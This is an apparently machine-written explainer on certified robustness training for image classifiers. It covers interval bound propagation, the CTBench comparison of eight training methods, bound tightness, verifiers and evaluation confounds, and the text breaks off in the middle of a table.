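# How certifiably robust networks differ from standard ones: loss-surface smoothness, shared errors, activation sparsity and out-of-distribution generalisation

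## How networks are trained and tested for certified robustness

A neural network is certifiably robust if a program can prove that no small change to a given input will change its prediction. Interest in such proofs arose because pixel changes too small for a person to notice can turn an image classifier's correct answer into a wrong one. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example. Search programs find these perturbations easily in ordinary networks, and a number of defences that worked against existing attacks later failed against stronger ones. A proof holds against every attack within a stated size limit, including attacks not yet invented.

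Proofs of this kind are rarely feasible for a network trained in the usual way. Certified training makes them feasible by including computed bounds on the network's outputs in the training loss. It also changes the pattern of the network's weights, how many neurons stay active, which inputs the network fails on and how accurate it is. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) is the fullest comparison of these effects. It measures the differences between eight kinds of robust network trained under one protocol.

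### The classifier and the worst case

The networks are ReLU classifiers, which take an image as a list of numbers and pass it through a sequence of layers. Each linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a constant vector $b$ (a convolution is a special case). After each linear layer except the last, every neuron applies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, so it is "on" when its input is positive and "off", with output zero, otherwise. The last layer gives one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

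A ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of its input. Each linear piece covers a region where no neuron switches between on and off, and the pieces meet where some neuron switches. A neuron is unstable in a region if it is on for some inputs there and off for others.

The perturbation radius $\epsilon$ sets how far each input value may move. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, $\epsilon = 2/255$ lets every value shift up or down by two of the 255 brightness steps. All values may shift at once and independently, so the allowed inputs form a box $B(x)$ around the image $x$. The network is robust at $x$ if the correct class keeps the highest logit everywhere in that box. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so its box has too many corners to check one by one.

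Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the training goal in the form that the field still uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong. The inner maximum is the loss at the most damaging perturbation of one image. The outer minimization finds weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average.

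Computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible at scale because the problem is NP-hard, so training methods estimate it. It matters a great deal whether the estimate is above or below the true value.

Adversarial training estimates the maximum loss over the box from below, since it uses the loss at a point found by an attack, which cannot exceed the maximum. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the box, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the box, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. *On the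 Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. On an image of a handwritten eight, 200 PGD steps with ten restarts found no perturbation that caused a misclassification, but an exhaustive search found one within the same radius that made the network classify the image as a two.

Certified training estimates from above. It computes an interval or some other enclosure that is sure to contain every output the network can produce on the box, and evaluates the loss at the worst corner of that enclosure. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, write the relation between the three quantities as

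$$L_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \max_{x'\in B(x)} L \;\le\; L_{\text{ver}}$$

with the adversarial loss on the left and the verified loss on the right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, spell out why the side matters. Training can push a lower bound down while the true worst case stays high, but an upper bound that comes down forces the true worst case down with it. The price of the upper bound is that it also penalises the network for failures that cannot occur.

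### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to get an upper bound, and every certified method in CTBench builds on it. It replaces each number in the network by an interval that must contain it. Mao, Balauca and Vechev illustrate it on a toy network with two inputs,

$$y = 2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad x_1,x_2\in[-1,1].$$

1. The sum $x_1+x_2$ is at least $-1-1=-2$ and at most $1+1=2$, so it lies in $[-2,2]$.
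2. ReLU never decreases, so its output range follows from the two endpoints: $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2)=0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2)=2$, which gives $[0,2]$.
3. Subtracting a number in $[0,2]$ from 2 leaves a number in $[0,2]$.

So $y\ge 0$ for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs, and the proof needed no search. The same rule applies to a real network. Gowal and colleagues describe each box by its centre $\mu$ and radius $r$. A linear layer sends the centre to $W\mu+b$ and the radius to $|W|r$, where $|W|$ is $W$ with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU layer acts separately on the endpoints $\mu-r$ and $\mu+r$. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

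IBP turns the bounds into a training loss by taking the lowest logit in the correct class's interval and the highest in every other class's. It then applies the usual loss function to these worst-case logits.

In the toy example the interval is exact. A slightly larger network shows how that can fail. Take

$$y = 3-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$$

on the same inputs. Each ReLU term lies in $[0,2]$, so IBP concludes that $y$ lies in $[-1,3]$ and cannot prove $y>0$. But the two neurons are never on together: when the sum is positive the second is off, and when it is negative the first is off. The true range is $[1,3]$. IBP treats the two terms as independent and ends up with a box twice as wide as necessary, which is a propagation tightness (true width over IBP width) of one half. Such errors compound from layer to layer.

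Early in training, the boxes are so wide that optimisation can break down, so Gowal and colleagues start with a radius of zero and raise it gradually to the target. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to exploding bounds and an imbalance between neurons in different on/off states. They proposed initialising the weights at a scale that keeps the boxes from growing, adding a penalty during the warm-up period, and placing a batch normalisation layer (which rescales activations using statistics of the current batch) before every ReLU. The IBP-based methods in CTBench all use these three changes.

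Networks trained with tighter bounds than IBP's have mostly done worse, although one would expect them to do better. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work attributing this to the optimisation problem, which becomes harder to solve as the bounds get tighter. In recent methods, researchers have therefore kept IBP and looked for ways to apply less of it.

### Eight training methods

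The eight methods in CTBench differ in how much of the box around an image they propagate through the network using interval bounds. PGD training propagates none of it and trains only on the single point that the attack returns.

EDAC also trains on single points, but chooses them differently. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, observed that networks late in adversarial training grow overconfident on their own adversarial examples while their robustness on new images declines. Their base method first adjusts the weights slightly to lower this confidence, measured by the variance of the logits, then generates new adversarial examples from the adjusted network and trains on them. EDAC is an extra-gradient version of this method.

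SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, is the first to use intervals. It runs a PGD attack, places a small box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ around the point found, shifts that box if necessary to keep it inside the full box, and applies IBP only to the small box. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the method becomes adversarial training, and at $\lambda=1$ it is IBP.

STAPS starts with the same kind of small box but propagates it with interval arithmetic through only the first part of the network. A PGD attack on the remaining layers then searches the resulting box for the worst point, separately for each wrong class. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) designed STAPS so that the overestimate from the first part and the underestimate from the second would partly cancel.

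TAPS, from the same paper, splits the network in the same way but sends the full box through the first part.

MTL-IBP propagates the full box through the whole network to compute an IBP loss for each image. De Palma and colleagues combine this with an adversarial loss for the same image and train on the weighted sum $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha L_{\text{IBP}}$, where $\alpha$ can be as low as 0.01.

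CROWN-IBP also uses the full box. It computes interval bounds for the hidden layers, then runs a backward pass that encloses each ReLU between straight lines to get tighter bounds at the output. CTBench uses a variant that takes less compute and bounds the loss directly, without a separate bound for each class.

IBP passes the full box through every layer and gives the resulting loss full weight.

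Of the six certified methods, only IBP and CROWN-IBP minimise a guaranteed upper bound on the true worst-case loss. The losses of SABR, STAPS, TAPS and MTL-IBP may fall below the true worst case, and Mao, Müller and colleagues call this sort of training "unsound". The term applies only to the training loss, because a separate program certifies the network after training, whichever loss was used.

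### Verifiers and the three accuracies

That program is the verifier. An incomplete verifier computes one set of bounds and stops. If the bounds show that the correct class always scores highest, the network is robust at that input. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, as it was with IBP in the second toy network above. A complete verifier can decide every case given enough time, and the standard technique is branch-and-bound.

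Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases to recover the precision that the bounds lose. In the toy network, the verifier would split on the sign of $x_1+x_2$. In the first case, the sum lies in $[0,2]$, the second neuron is off, and interval arithmetic gives $y\in[1,3]$. In the second, the sum lies in $[-2,0]$, the first neuron is off, and again $y\in[1,3]$. Since $y$ is positive in both cases, $y>0$ everywhere.

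On a real network, the verifier first computes bounds over the whole box. If these fail to prove robustness, it runs an attack, since one successful perturbation disproves robustness. If the attack fails too, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and repeats the procedure on each. Once a case contains no unstable neurons, the network is linear there and the verifier can find an exact answer. With $k$ unstable neurons there can be up to $2^k$ cases, so the computation a proof requires depends heavily on $k$. De Palma and colleagues note that for adversarially trained networks the procedure does not finish in feasible time.

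Three measures come out of these tests, each a share of the test images:

- Natural accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly without any perturbation.
- Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried.
- Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust within the radius.

True robust accuracy always lies between certified accuracy and adversarial accuracy. The gap between them consists of images for which the verifier found no proof of robustness and the attack found no counterexample.

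A certificate shows that the prediction is constant across the box, but not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a wrong prediction can have a valid certificate, even when someone has already attacked the image. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by using the labels of test images, but images in actual use have no labels.

### Randomised smoothing

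A separate line of work obtains guarantees without bounding the network at all. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and lets the network's answers vote. If the leading class has a vote share of at least $p_0$ and the runner-up at most $p_1$, the outcome of the vote cannot change within a radius of

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_0)-\Phi^{-1}(p_1)\right)$$

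where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee differs from an interval certificate in several ways. It concerns the vote and not the underlying network. It holds with high probability and not with certainty, because $p_0$ and $p_1$ are confidence bounds from a finite sample. It usually limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, where IBP limits the change to each pixel value. And it works with almost any architecture and training routine, so there is no reason to expect the base network to acquire the properties that interval bounds impose. CTBench covers only deterministic methods.

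### The design of CTBench

Before CTBench, papers on certified training tended to copy the scores for competing methods from earlier publications, even where the verifier, time limit and training schedule differed. Mao, Balauca and Vechev put all eight methods into one library and retuned each one. They also fixed batch normalisation by setting the batch statistics once per batch, where some earlier code changed them several times within one training step.

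The main experiments all use a single architecture, CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers and more than ten million parameters. Batch normalisation and a ReLU follow every layer but the last. The experiments use MNIST (handwritten digits) with radii of 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) with radii of 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet (somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes) with a radius of 1/255. The MNIST radii are much larger than the others, since 0.1 equals 25.5/255.

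Training begins with a warm-up phase in which the radius grows from zero to its target, then continues at that radius. It takes from 70 passes over the data on MNIST to 240 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Certification starts with the fast IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds. Only the images they fail to certify go to MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that works with more precise shapes than boxes. Each image gets at most 1,000 seconds and counts as uncertified if no proof is found by then, even if the network is robust there.

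The tuned settings differ a good deal from one radius to another:

| Setting | Training radius | Small-box share λ (SABR / STAPS) | ReLU layers TAPS leaves to PGD | IBP weight in MTL-IBP | L1 penalty, PGD / EDAC (×10⁻⁶) | L1 penalty, certified methods (×10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 3 | 0.02 | 10 / 10 | 1–10 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 / 5 | 1–2 |
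| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 2/255; SABR and STAPS 3/255 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 5 | 0.01 | 20 / 5 | 1–5 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.7 / 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 1/255 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 1 | 0.05 | 50 / 10 | 10–50 |

Methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP mix IBP and adversarial training in quite different proportions depending on the setting. At MNIST 0.3 and CIFAR-10 8/255, the newer methods are fairly close to IBP, with small boxes at 70 to 90 per cent of the full radius and half the weight on the IBP loss. At CIFAR-10 2/255, they are close to adversarial training, and SABR's box has a radius of only 0.3/255. Comparing SABR at small and large perturbation radii therefore partly compares two training objectives.

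### Differences that could confound the comparisons

CTBench aims to give every method its best chance at high certified accuracy. This is sensible for ranking methods but less suited to isolating the effect of the certified loss on a network, because the groups also differ in other ways.

The adversarially trained networks use Kaiming initialisation, a common default for ReLU networks, while the certified ones use the initialisation of Shi and colleagues, which is designed to keep interval bounds narrow. Some of the difference between the finished networks could therefore come from how their weights were initialised.

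The warm-up regulariser is probably the most troublesome confound. Only the certified methods use it, at a weight of 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on TinyImageNet. It directly affects whether neurons are on or off, and two of the properties CTBench measures are the shares of unstable and active neurons. The regulariser's effects may persist after it stops at the end of the warm-up.

The L1 penalty also varies by method. It grows with the total size of the network's weights and so pushes many of them towards zero. At MNIST 0.1, the PGD and EDAC networks have ten times the penalty of SABR, TAPS and STAPS, and the same penalty as MTL-IBP. At CIFAR-10 8/255, the certified methods have none. Since small weights tend to make a network smoother by themselves, this difference may well improve the adversarial group's results on some measures.

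The MNIST networks tested at a radius of 0.1 are trained at 0.2. All eight methods do this, so the larger radius is not a difference between adversarial and certified training. It does affect comparisons across radii, because the networks tested at 0.3 are also trained at 0.3, so the two groups' training radii differ by only half as much as their test radii. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only SABR and STAPS train at a larger radius (3/255), so comparing them with the other methods also involves a difference in training radius.

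Training and testing still differ in smaller ways between methods. On MNIST at perturbation radius 0.1, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP put 30 per cent of the loss weight on unperturbed images, while the other four methods put none. MTL-IBP also averages its network weights during training, which not every method does. Adversarial accuracy for the PGD and EDAC networks is measured with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. For the certified networks, it is measured with PGD and the verifier's own attack. Mao, Balauca and Vechev judge these two evaluations similarly strong.

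Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, add two objections to CTBench's design. First, every certified method has settings that trade natural accuracy against certified accuracy, but CTBench reports only one point on the trade-off curve for each method, often one that favours certified accuracy. Second, CTBench tunes on the same images it uses for the final scores, which is common in the field and tends to inflate the results. The first objection applies to the networks' properties as much as to their accuracy, because each point on the curve is a different network with its own weights and pattern of active neurons.

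## What interval training does to a network's weights

IBP computes loose boxes for most networks, but not for networks trained with it. Gowal and colleagues reported this in 2018 as something of a surprise, because earlier work had suggested that certifying many images would take more precise bounds that need more computation. Training changed their networks until the simple bounds were nearly exact. The rule for computing the boxes stays the same throughout training, so the change must lie in the weights. Mao, Müller and colleagues identified the change in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), and CTBench later applied their measure to its own networks.

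### Weights that cancel

The effect is easiest to see in a deep linear network, a stack of linear layers with no ReLUs between them. Such a network is equivalent to a single matrix, but IBP works through it layer by layer and loses precision. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) traces this loss to the wrapping effect. A linear layer generally tilts the box it receives, and IBP has to enclose the tilted shape in a larger, axis-aligned box.

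Take two layers $W_1$ and $W_2$ and an input box of radius $\epsilon$ in every coordinate. As in the previous section, a layer $W$ multiplies the radius by $|W|$. The network as a whole is the single matrix $W_2W_1$, so multiplying the layers first gives the best possible output box. IBP takes absolute values first and multiplies afterwards:

$$r_{\text{best}} = |W_2W_1|\,\epsilon, \qquad r_{\text{IBP}} = |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon$$

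Here $\epsilon$ stands for a vector with the same radius in every entry. Both boxes have the same centre, and propagation tightness is the ratio of their radii, $\tau = r_{\text{best}}/r_{\text{IBP}}$, computed separately for each output.

A small example shows where the two radii part ways. Let

$$W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden neurons compute $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, and the output is their sum, $2x_1$. The second input cancels, so the output can move by at most $2\epsilon$. IBP gives each hidden neuron a radius of $2\epsilon$ and the output a radius of $4\epsilon$, so the tightness is 0.5. The output could reach $4\epsilon$ only if $x_2$ were $+\epsilon$ for one neuron and $-\epsilon$ for the other at the same time.

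If the $-1$ becomes $1$, both hidden neurons compute $x_1+x_2$, and the output is $2x_1+2x_2$, which can move by $4\epsilon$. IBP's box is the same as before, but now it is exact, so the tightness is 1.

Each hidden neuron provides a path from a given input to a given output, and each path contributes the product of its two weights. The best box uses the absolute value of the sum of these products, whereas IBP uses the sum of their absolute values. The two differ only when some paths push the output up and others push it down, because IBP doesn't account for the cancellation between them.

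The second network in the example is tighter but less robust, because its output varies twice as much over the same inputs. Tightness measures how accurate IBP's box is, and a network with a tightness of 1 can still be fragile. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes every box wider but doesn't change the tightness.

The example also suggests why training on IBP bounds would remove cancellation. The two networks have equally wide IBP boxes, so the loss penalises them equally for lack of robustness, but the network without cancellation responds twice as strongly to its inputs.

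The looseness caused by cancellation can become extreme over many layers. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example from recurrent networks, which repeatedly update the same internal state. Each update in the example rotates a two-number state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15 per cent and adds a small uncertain input of size up to $\epsilon$. The true state never gets further than about $4.7\epsilon$ from zero, but the IBP box grows by a fifth at each step and reaches about $93\epsilon$ in each coordinate after twenty steps. Some architectures avoid the problem by design. Mamba, a sequence model, carries each number of its state forward by multiplying it by a non-negative factor, so nothing cancels in this step and the step adds no looseness of its own.

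### The price of exact bounds

Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if IBP's box is the best possible one for every input box. For two linear layers, this holds if and only if, for each pair of an input and an output, all paths with nonzero weight between them have the same sign. Networks with no negative weights always meet this condition, but they perform poorly. Networks with some negative weights can also meet it.

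This condition severely restricts the signs in $W_2W_1$. Any two inputs and two outputs are joined by four paths through each hidden neuron. Each of the four weights involved appears in exactly two of these paths, so the product of the four path values is a square and therefore positive. If the network is propagation invariant, each path has the same sign as the matching entry of $W_2W_1$. The four signs in any two-by-two block of $W_2W_1$ must then multiply to plus one, so any three of them determine the fourth.

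The signs in one row and one column determine all the other signs in the matrix. A $d \times d$ product matrix with no zero weights therefore has $2d-1$ free signs out of $d^2$. With ten inputs and ten outputs, 19 of the 100 signs are free.

For any two outputs of a classifier, either every input must move both in the same direction, or every input must move them in opposite directions. If brightening pixel A raises the "cat" score and brightening pixel B lowers it, then brightening A must raise the "dog" score and brightening B must lower it, or the reverse. With three classes, at least two scores must move in the same direction as each other for every pixel, so they can differ only in how much they move. More layers make the condition stricter, because more paths have to share a sign.

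Verification becomes trivial when IBP computes the tightest possible box around the logit differences (every other class's logit minus the correct one's). An image is robust if and only if that box lies entirely below zero, so IBP alone can determine whether each image is robust.

### Tightness before and during training

An untrained network is nowhere near this condition. Mao and colleagues calculated the tightness of a two-layer linear network with random Gaussian weights and $n$ hidden neurons, as the ratio of the two expected radii:

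$$\tau(n)=\frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)}{n\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n}{2}\right)}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The approximation reflects the fact that a sum of $n$ random terms with mixed signs grows like $\sqrt n$, while the sum of their absolute values grows like $n$. At a width of 500, typical of the second-to-last layer of CNN7, the tightness is about 0.056.

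Tightness falls exponentially with depth. With $L$ layers, none narrower than $n$, it is at most $\tau(n)^{\lfloor L/2\rfloor}$. For six random linear layers of width 500, it is already below 0.0002. ReLUs help a little, because they switch off about half the neurons and so halve the effective width. For wide two-layer networks, this multiplies the tightness by $\sqrt2$, and simulations on MNIST gave factors of 1.417 and 1.423.

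The formula does not depend on the scale of the random weights. The special initialisation of the certified networks, one of the confounds in CTBench, therefore controls the size of the boxes but does not change their tightness, so it cannot directly explain a difference in tightness between certified and adversarially trained networks.

Mao and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, IBP training raises tightness. Let $R(\epsilon)$ be the average loss computed from the IBP boxes at radius $\epsilon$, and $R(0)$ the ordinary loss. Then

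$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta\big(R(\epsilon)-R(0)\big),\,\nabla_\theta \tau\big\rangle \le 0,$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The difference $R(\epsilon)-R(0)$ is the extra loss that comes from the boxes having any width at all. A small gradient step against this extra loss therefore raises the tightness or, at worst, leaves it unchanged.

The proof needs rather strong assumptions:

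- The network is deep and linear, the loss is cross-entropy, and all input values lie between $-1$ and $1$.
- Every entry of $|W_2W_1|$ is the same fraction $\tau$ of the corresponding entry of $|W_2||W_1|$, and this remains true for nearby weights.
- When the weights change, the entries of $|W_2W_1|$ change much less, in relative terms, than those of $|W_2||W_1|$. It is enough for the ratio of the two relative gradients to stay below $1/(1+4M)$, where $M$ is the largest row sum of $|W_2W_1|$. For $M=1$ the limit is one fifth, and for $M=10$ it is 1/41.

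The proof is machine-checked in Lean, so the only doubt is how far the theorem applies. In real networks, tightness differs between outputs, which breaks the second assumption. The theorem also covers only the extra loss, while training follows the gradient of the whole loss, and the ordinary part may have the opposite effect. The theorem gives a mechanism by which IBP training could raise tightness, but the evidence that it does so in practice comes from experiments.

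### Measuring tightness in ReLU networks

Finding the best box for a ReLU network over a whole perturbation region is as hard as verifying the network. Mao and colleagues therefore measure tightness locally. In a small enough region around an image, no neuron switches on or off, so the network is linear there. They delete the neurons that are off and compute the tightness ratio for the linear network that remains. The result is exact for an infinitely small box and approximate for larger ones.

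The approximation misses any looseness that comes from neurons switching on or off inside the box. The second toy network of the previous section, $y = 3-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$, is an extreme case. Only one of its neurons is on near almost any input, so its local tightness is 1, compared with one half over the full input box.

The approximation is more accurate for trained networks than for this toy example, because few of their neurons are unstable at the usual radii. Mao and colleagues checked it on a three-layer convolutional network against exact values from mixed-integer programming, a slow but complete optimisation method. For MNIST networks trained at a radius of 0.05, the relative error stayed below 0.5 per cent up to that radius and reached 2.2 per cent at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, it stayed below 0.3 per cent for a PGD-trained network, while for an IBP-trained one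 the local measure was consistently about 1.2 per cent too high. These errors are far smaller than the differences between training methods, which span several orders of magnitude. However, the check covers only a small network, and exact values would be far harder to compute for a network the size of CNN7.

### How much tightness each method produces

The clearest comparison uses a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It includes PGD, SABR, IBP and two older certified methods, COLT and IBP-R. COLT trains with more precise shapes than boxes and uses no IBP bounds, while IBP-R adds a light IBP penalty to adversarial training.

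| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Certified accuracy (%), 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified accuracy (%), 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | – | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

At 2/255 the IBP network is 800 times tighter than the PGD network. At 8/255 both SABR and IBP come close to propagation invariance. At both radii, tighter networks have lower natural accuracy. The network with the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 has a tightness of only 0.033, but at 8/255 the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so small differences between those rows and the others may reflect training details.

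Mao and colleagues then trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. Tightness rose with the radius under IBP and SABR, to as much as 0.98, but barely changed under PGD. At radii up to 0.005 (a little over 1/255), the pressure towards high tightness lowered both certified and natural accuracy. From 0.01 upwards, it made enough additional images provable to raise certified accuracy.

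SABR makes it possible to separate the effect of interval bounds from that of the radius, because its parameter $\lambda$ controls how much of the full box goes through IBP. In a sweep on CNN7 at 2/255, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 sharply reduced tightness, and both natural and certified accuracy improved until $\lambda$ reached 0.4 and tightness fell below 0.5. A similar sweep with STAPS showed a weaker version of the same pattern. When Mao and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and the radius $\epsilon$ together, tightness depended almost entirely on $\lambda\epsilon$, the size of the box that IBP propagates. The radius itself had little further influence, except on MNIST at radii above 0.2.

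So a network's weights reflect the intervals in its training loss much more than its robustness target, and the best amount of interval training has to be tuned. CTBench's $\lambda$ for SABR at 2/255 is a quarter of the turning point in this sweep. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because CTBench used a larger training radius, shrank the boxes further after every ReLU, and gave the verifier five times as long per image.

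### Width and depth

If random weights lose tightness polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, training has to recover much more tightness in a deep network than in a wide one. Mao and colleagues tested this by training networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They measured the share of training images that IBP could certify, which shows how well a network fits its data under the constraint. The fit improved up to seven layers and then got worse, whereas an unconstrained network should fit better with more layers. Tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose. They interpret this to mean that the constraint on the weights begins to outweigh the added capacity. By contrast, widening CNN7 from half to sixteen times its usual width improved the fit at every step, with diminishing returns and a gradual fall in tightness.

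They also give a theoretical reason to avoid narrow layers. If the data have only $k$ underlying dimensions within a much larger input space, a linear network can compress every data point through a layer of width $k$ and restore it perfectly. But when the input is a box, the smallest box containing the outputs is wider by a factor that grows like $\sqrt k$, and IBP's box is wider by a factor of about $0.64k$. For $k=100$, these factors are roughly 8 and 64. If the layer is as wide as the input, the network can pass everything through unchanged, and neither box grows.

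The gains on test images are smaller than one might expect from this theory. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for CNN7 at its standard width and at a larger one.

| Setting | Method | Widening | Standard | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | IBP | 4× | 98.10 | 98.23 |
| MNIST 0.1 | SABR | 4× | 98.20 | 98.32 |
| MNIST 0.3 | IBP | 4× | 93.26 | 93.35 |
| MNIST 0.3 | SABR | 4× | 93.38 | 93.85 |
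| CIFAR-10 2/255 | IBP | 2× | 55.85 | 56.18 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | IBP-R | 2× | 60.87 | 62.03 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | SABR | 2× | 62.84 | 63.28 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | IBP | 2× | 34.17 | 33.98 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | SABR | 2× | 34.12 | 34.95 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | IBP | 2× | 19.46 | 19.92 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | SABR | 2× | 21.21 | 21.36 |

In Mao and colleagues' results, widening the IBP network at 8/255 slightly lowered its certified accuracy, although they write that width improves it in all settings. Several of the gains are also about as large as chance variation. When CTBench repeated its training runs with three random seeds, the standard deviation for IBP at 2/255 was 0.68 points, twice the gain from width in that setting. The gains for IBP-R at 2/255 and SABR at MNIST 0.3 look more reliable. A plain fully connected network on MNIST gained far more, with certified accuracy rising from 67.7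 to 79.9 per cent as its layers grew from 100 to 400 neurons, but the 100-neuron version was probably too small for the task.

Kaulen and colleagues retested the claim about architecture on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by comparing whole trade-off curves between natural and certified accuracy. The wide CNN7 did very well across the curve but did not dominate it. With SABR, more than half of the best networks had the standard width, especially those with high certified accuracy. A five-layer network was among the best for both MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP. The verifier had only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks. These results suggest that a wider network is worth trying but is not guaranteed to be better.

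### Does less constraint mean more certified accuracy?

In CTBench, Mao, Balauca and Vechev use tightness to measure how strongly each method regularises a network, and plot it against certified accuracy for the six certified methods. At the small radii (MNIST 0.1 and CIFAR-10 2/255), they find that the less tight network always has the higher certified accuracy, and the best networks have a tightness near zero. At the large radii (MNIST 0.3 and CIFAR-10 8/255), all the networks are much tighter, and there is no clear relation between tightness and certified accuracy.

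Each of these comparisons uses six networks. At CIFAR-10 2/255, the methods' certified accuracy ranges from 55.99 to 64.41 per cent, far more than the variation between seeds. This is good evidence that heavy interval regularisation lowers certified accuracy there. At MNIST 0.1, the range is only 0.31 points, so the perfect ordering may be partly due to chance.

Tightness may show no relation to certified accuracy at the large radii simply because the methods perform about equally well there. The six MNIST networks at radius 0.3 lie within 0.31 points of each other, and five of the six CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 lie within 0.30, with standard deviations between seeds of up to 0.62. The exception is CROWN-IBP, at 32.59 per cent. Kaulen and colleagues later raised it to 34.41 with more thorough tuning and the original, slower form of its loss, so the gap was at least partly due to set-up.

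Mao, Balauca and Vechev are inconsistent about where reducing regularisation matters most. In the abstract, they call it crucial "especially for large radii". In the section on regularisation, they write that the effect is "more pronounced when $\epsilon$ is small" and warn that careless reduction can hurt, above all at large radii. They repeat this second view in their discussion, and their measurements support it. The two views could be reconciled if the abstract means that large radii demand more care.

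Their tuned settings also support this, since they give MTL-IBP's interval loss far less weight at small radii. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the search covered only the values 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 at small radii and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at large ones, which built in much of the contrast. The 0.01 chosen for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was also the lowest value tried, so a lower one might have done better. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, Kaulen and colleagues used a smaller weight and rescaled training radii, which raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy from 27.73 to 30.67 per cent and also improved natural accuracy.

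When Mao, Balauca and Vechev gradually reduced the interval component of SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP at a perturbation radius of 2/255, certified and natural accuracy at first rose together. Past a certain point, natural accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell steeply, as the networks came to resemble adversarially trained ones.

### Cheap and complete verifiers

Mao, Balauca and Vechev certified each of their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with three verifiers: IBP, the somewhat more precise CROWN-IBP, and the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB. The comparison shows what tightness is useful for. All figures are percentages of the test images.

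| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
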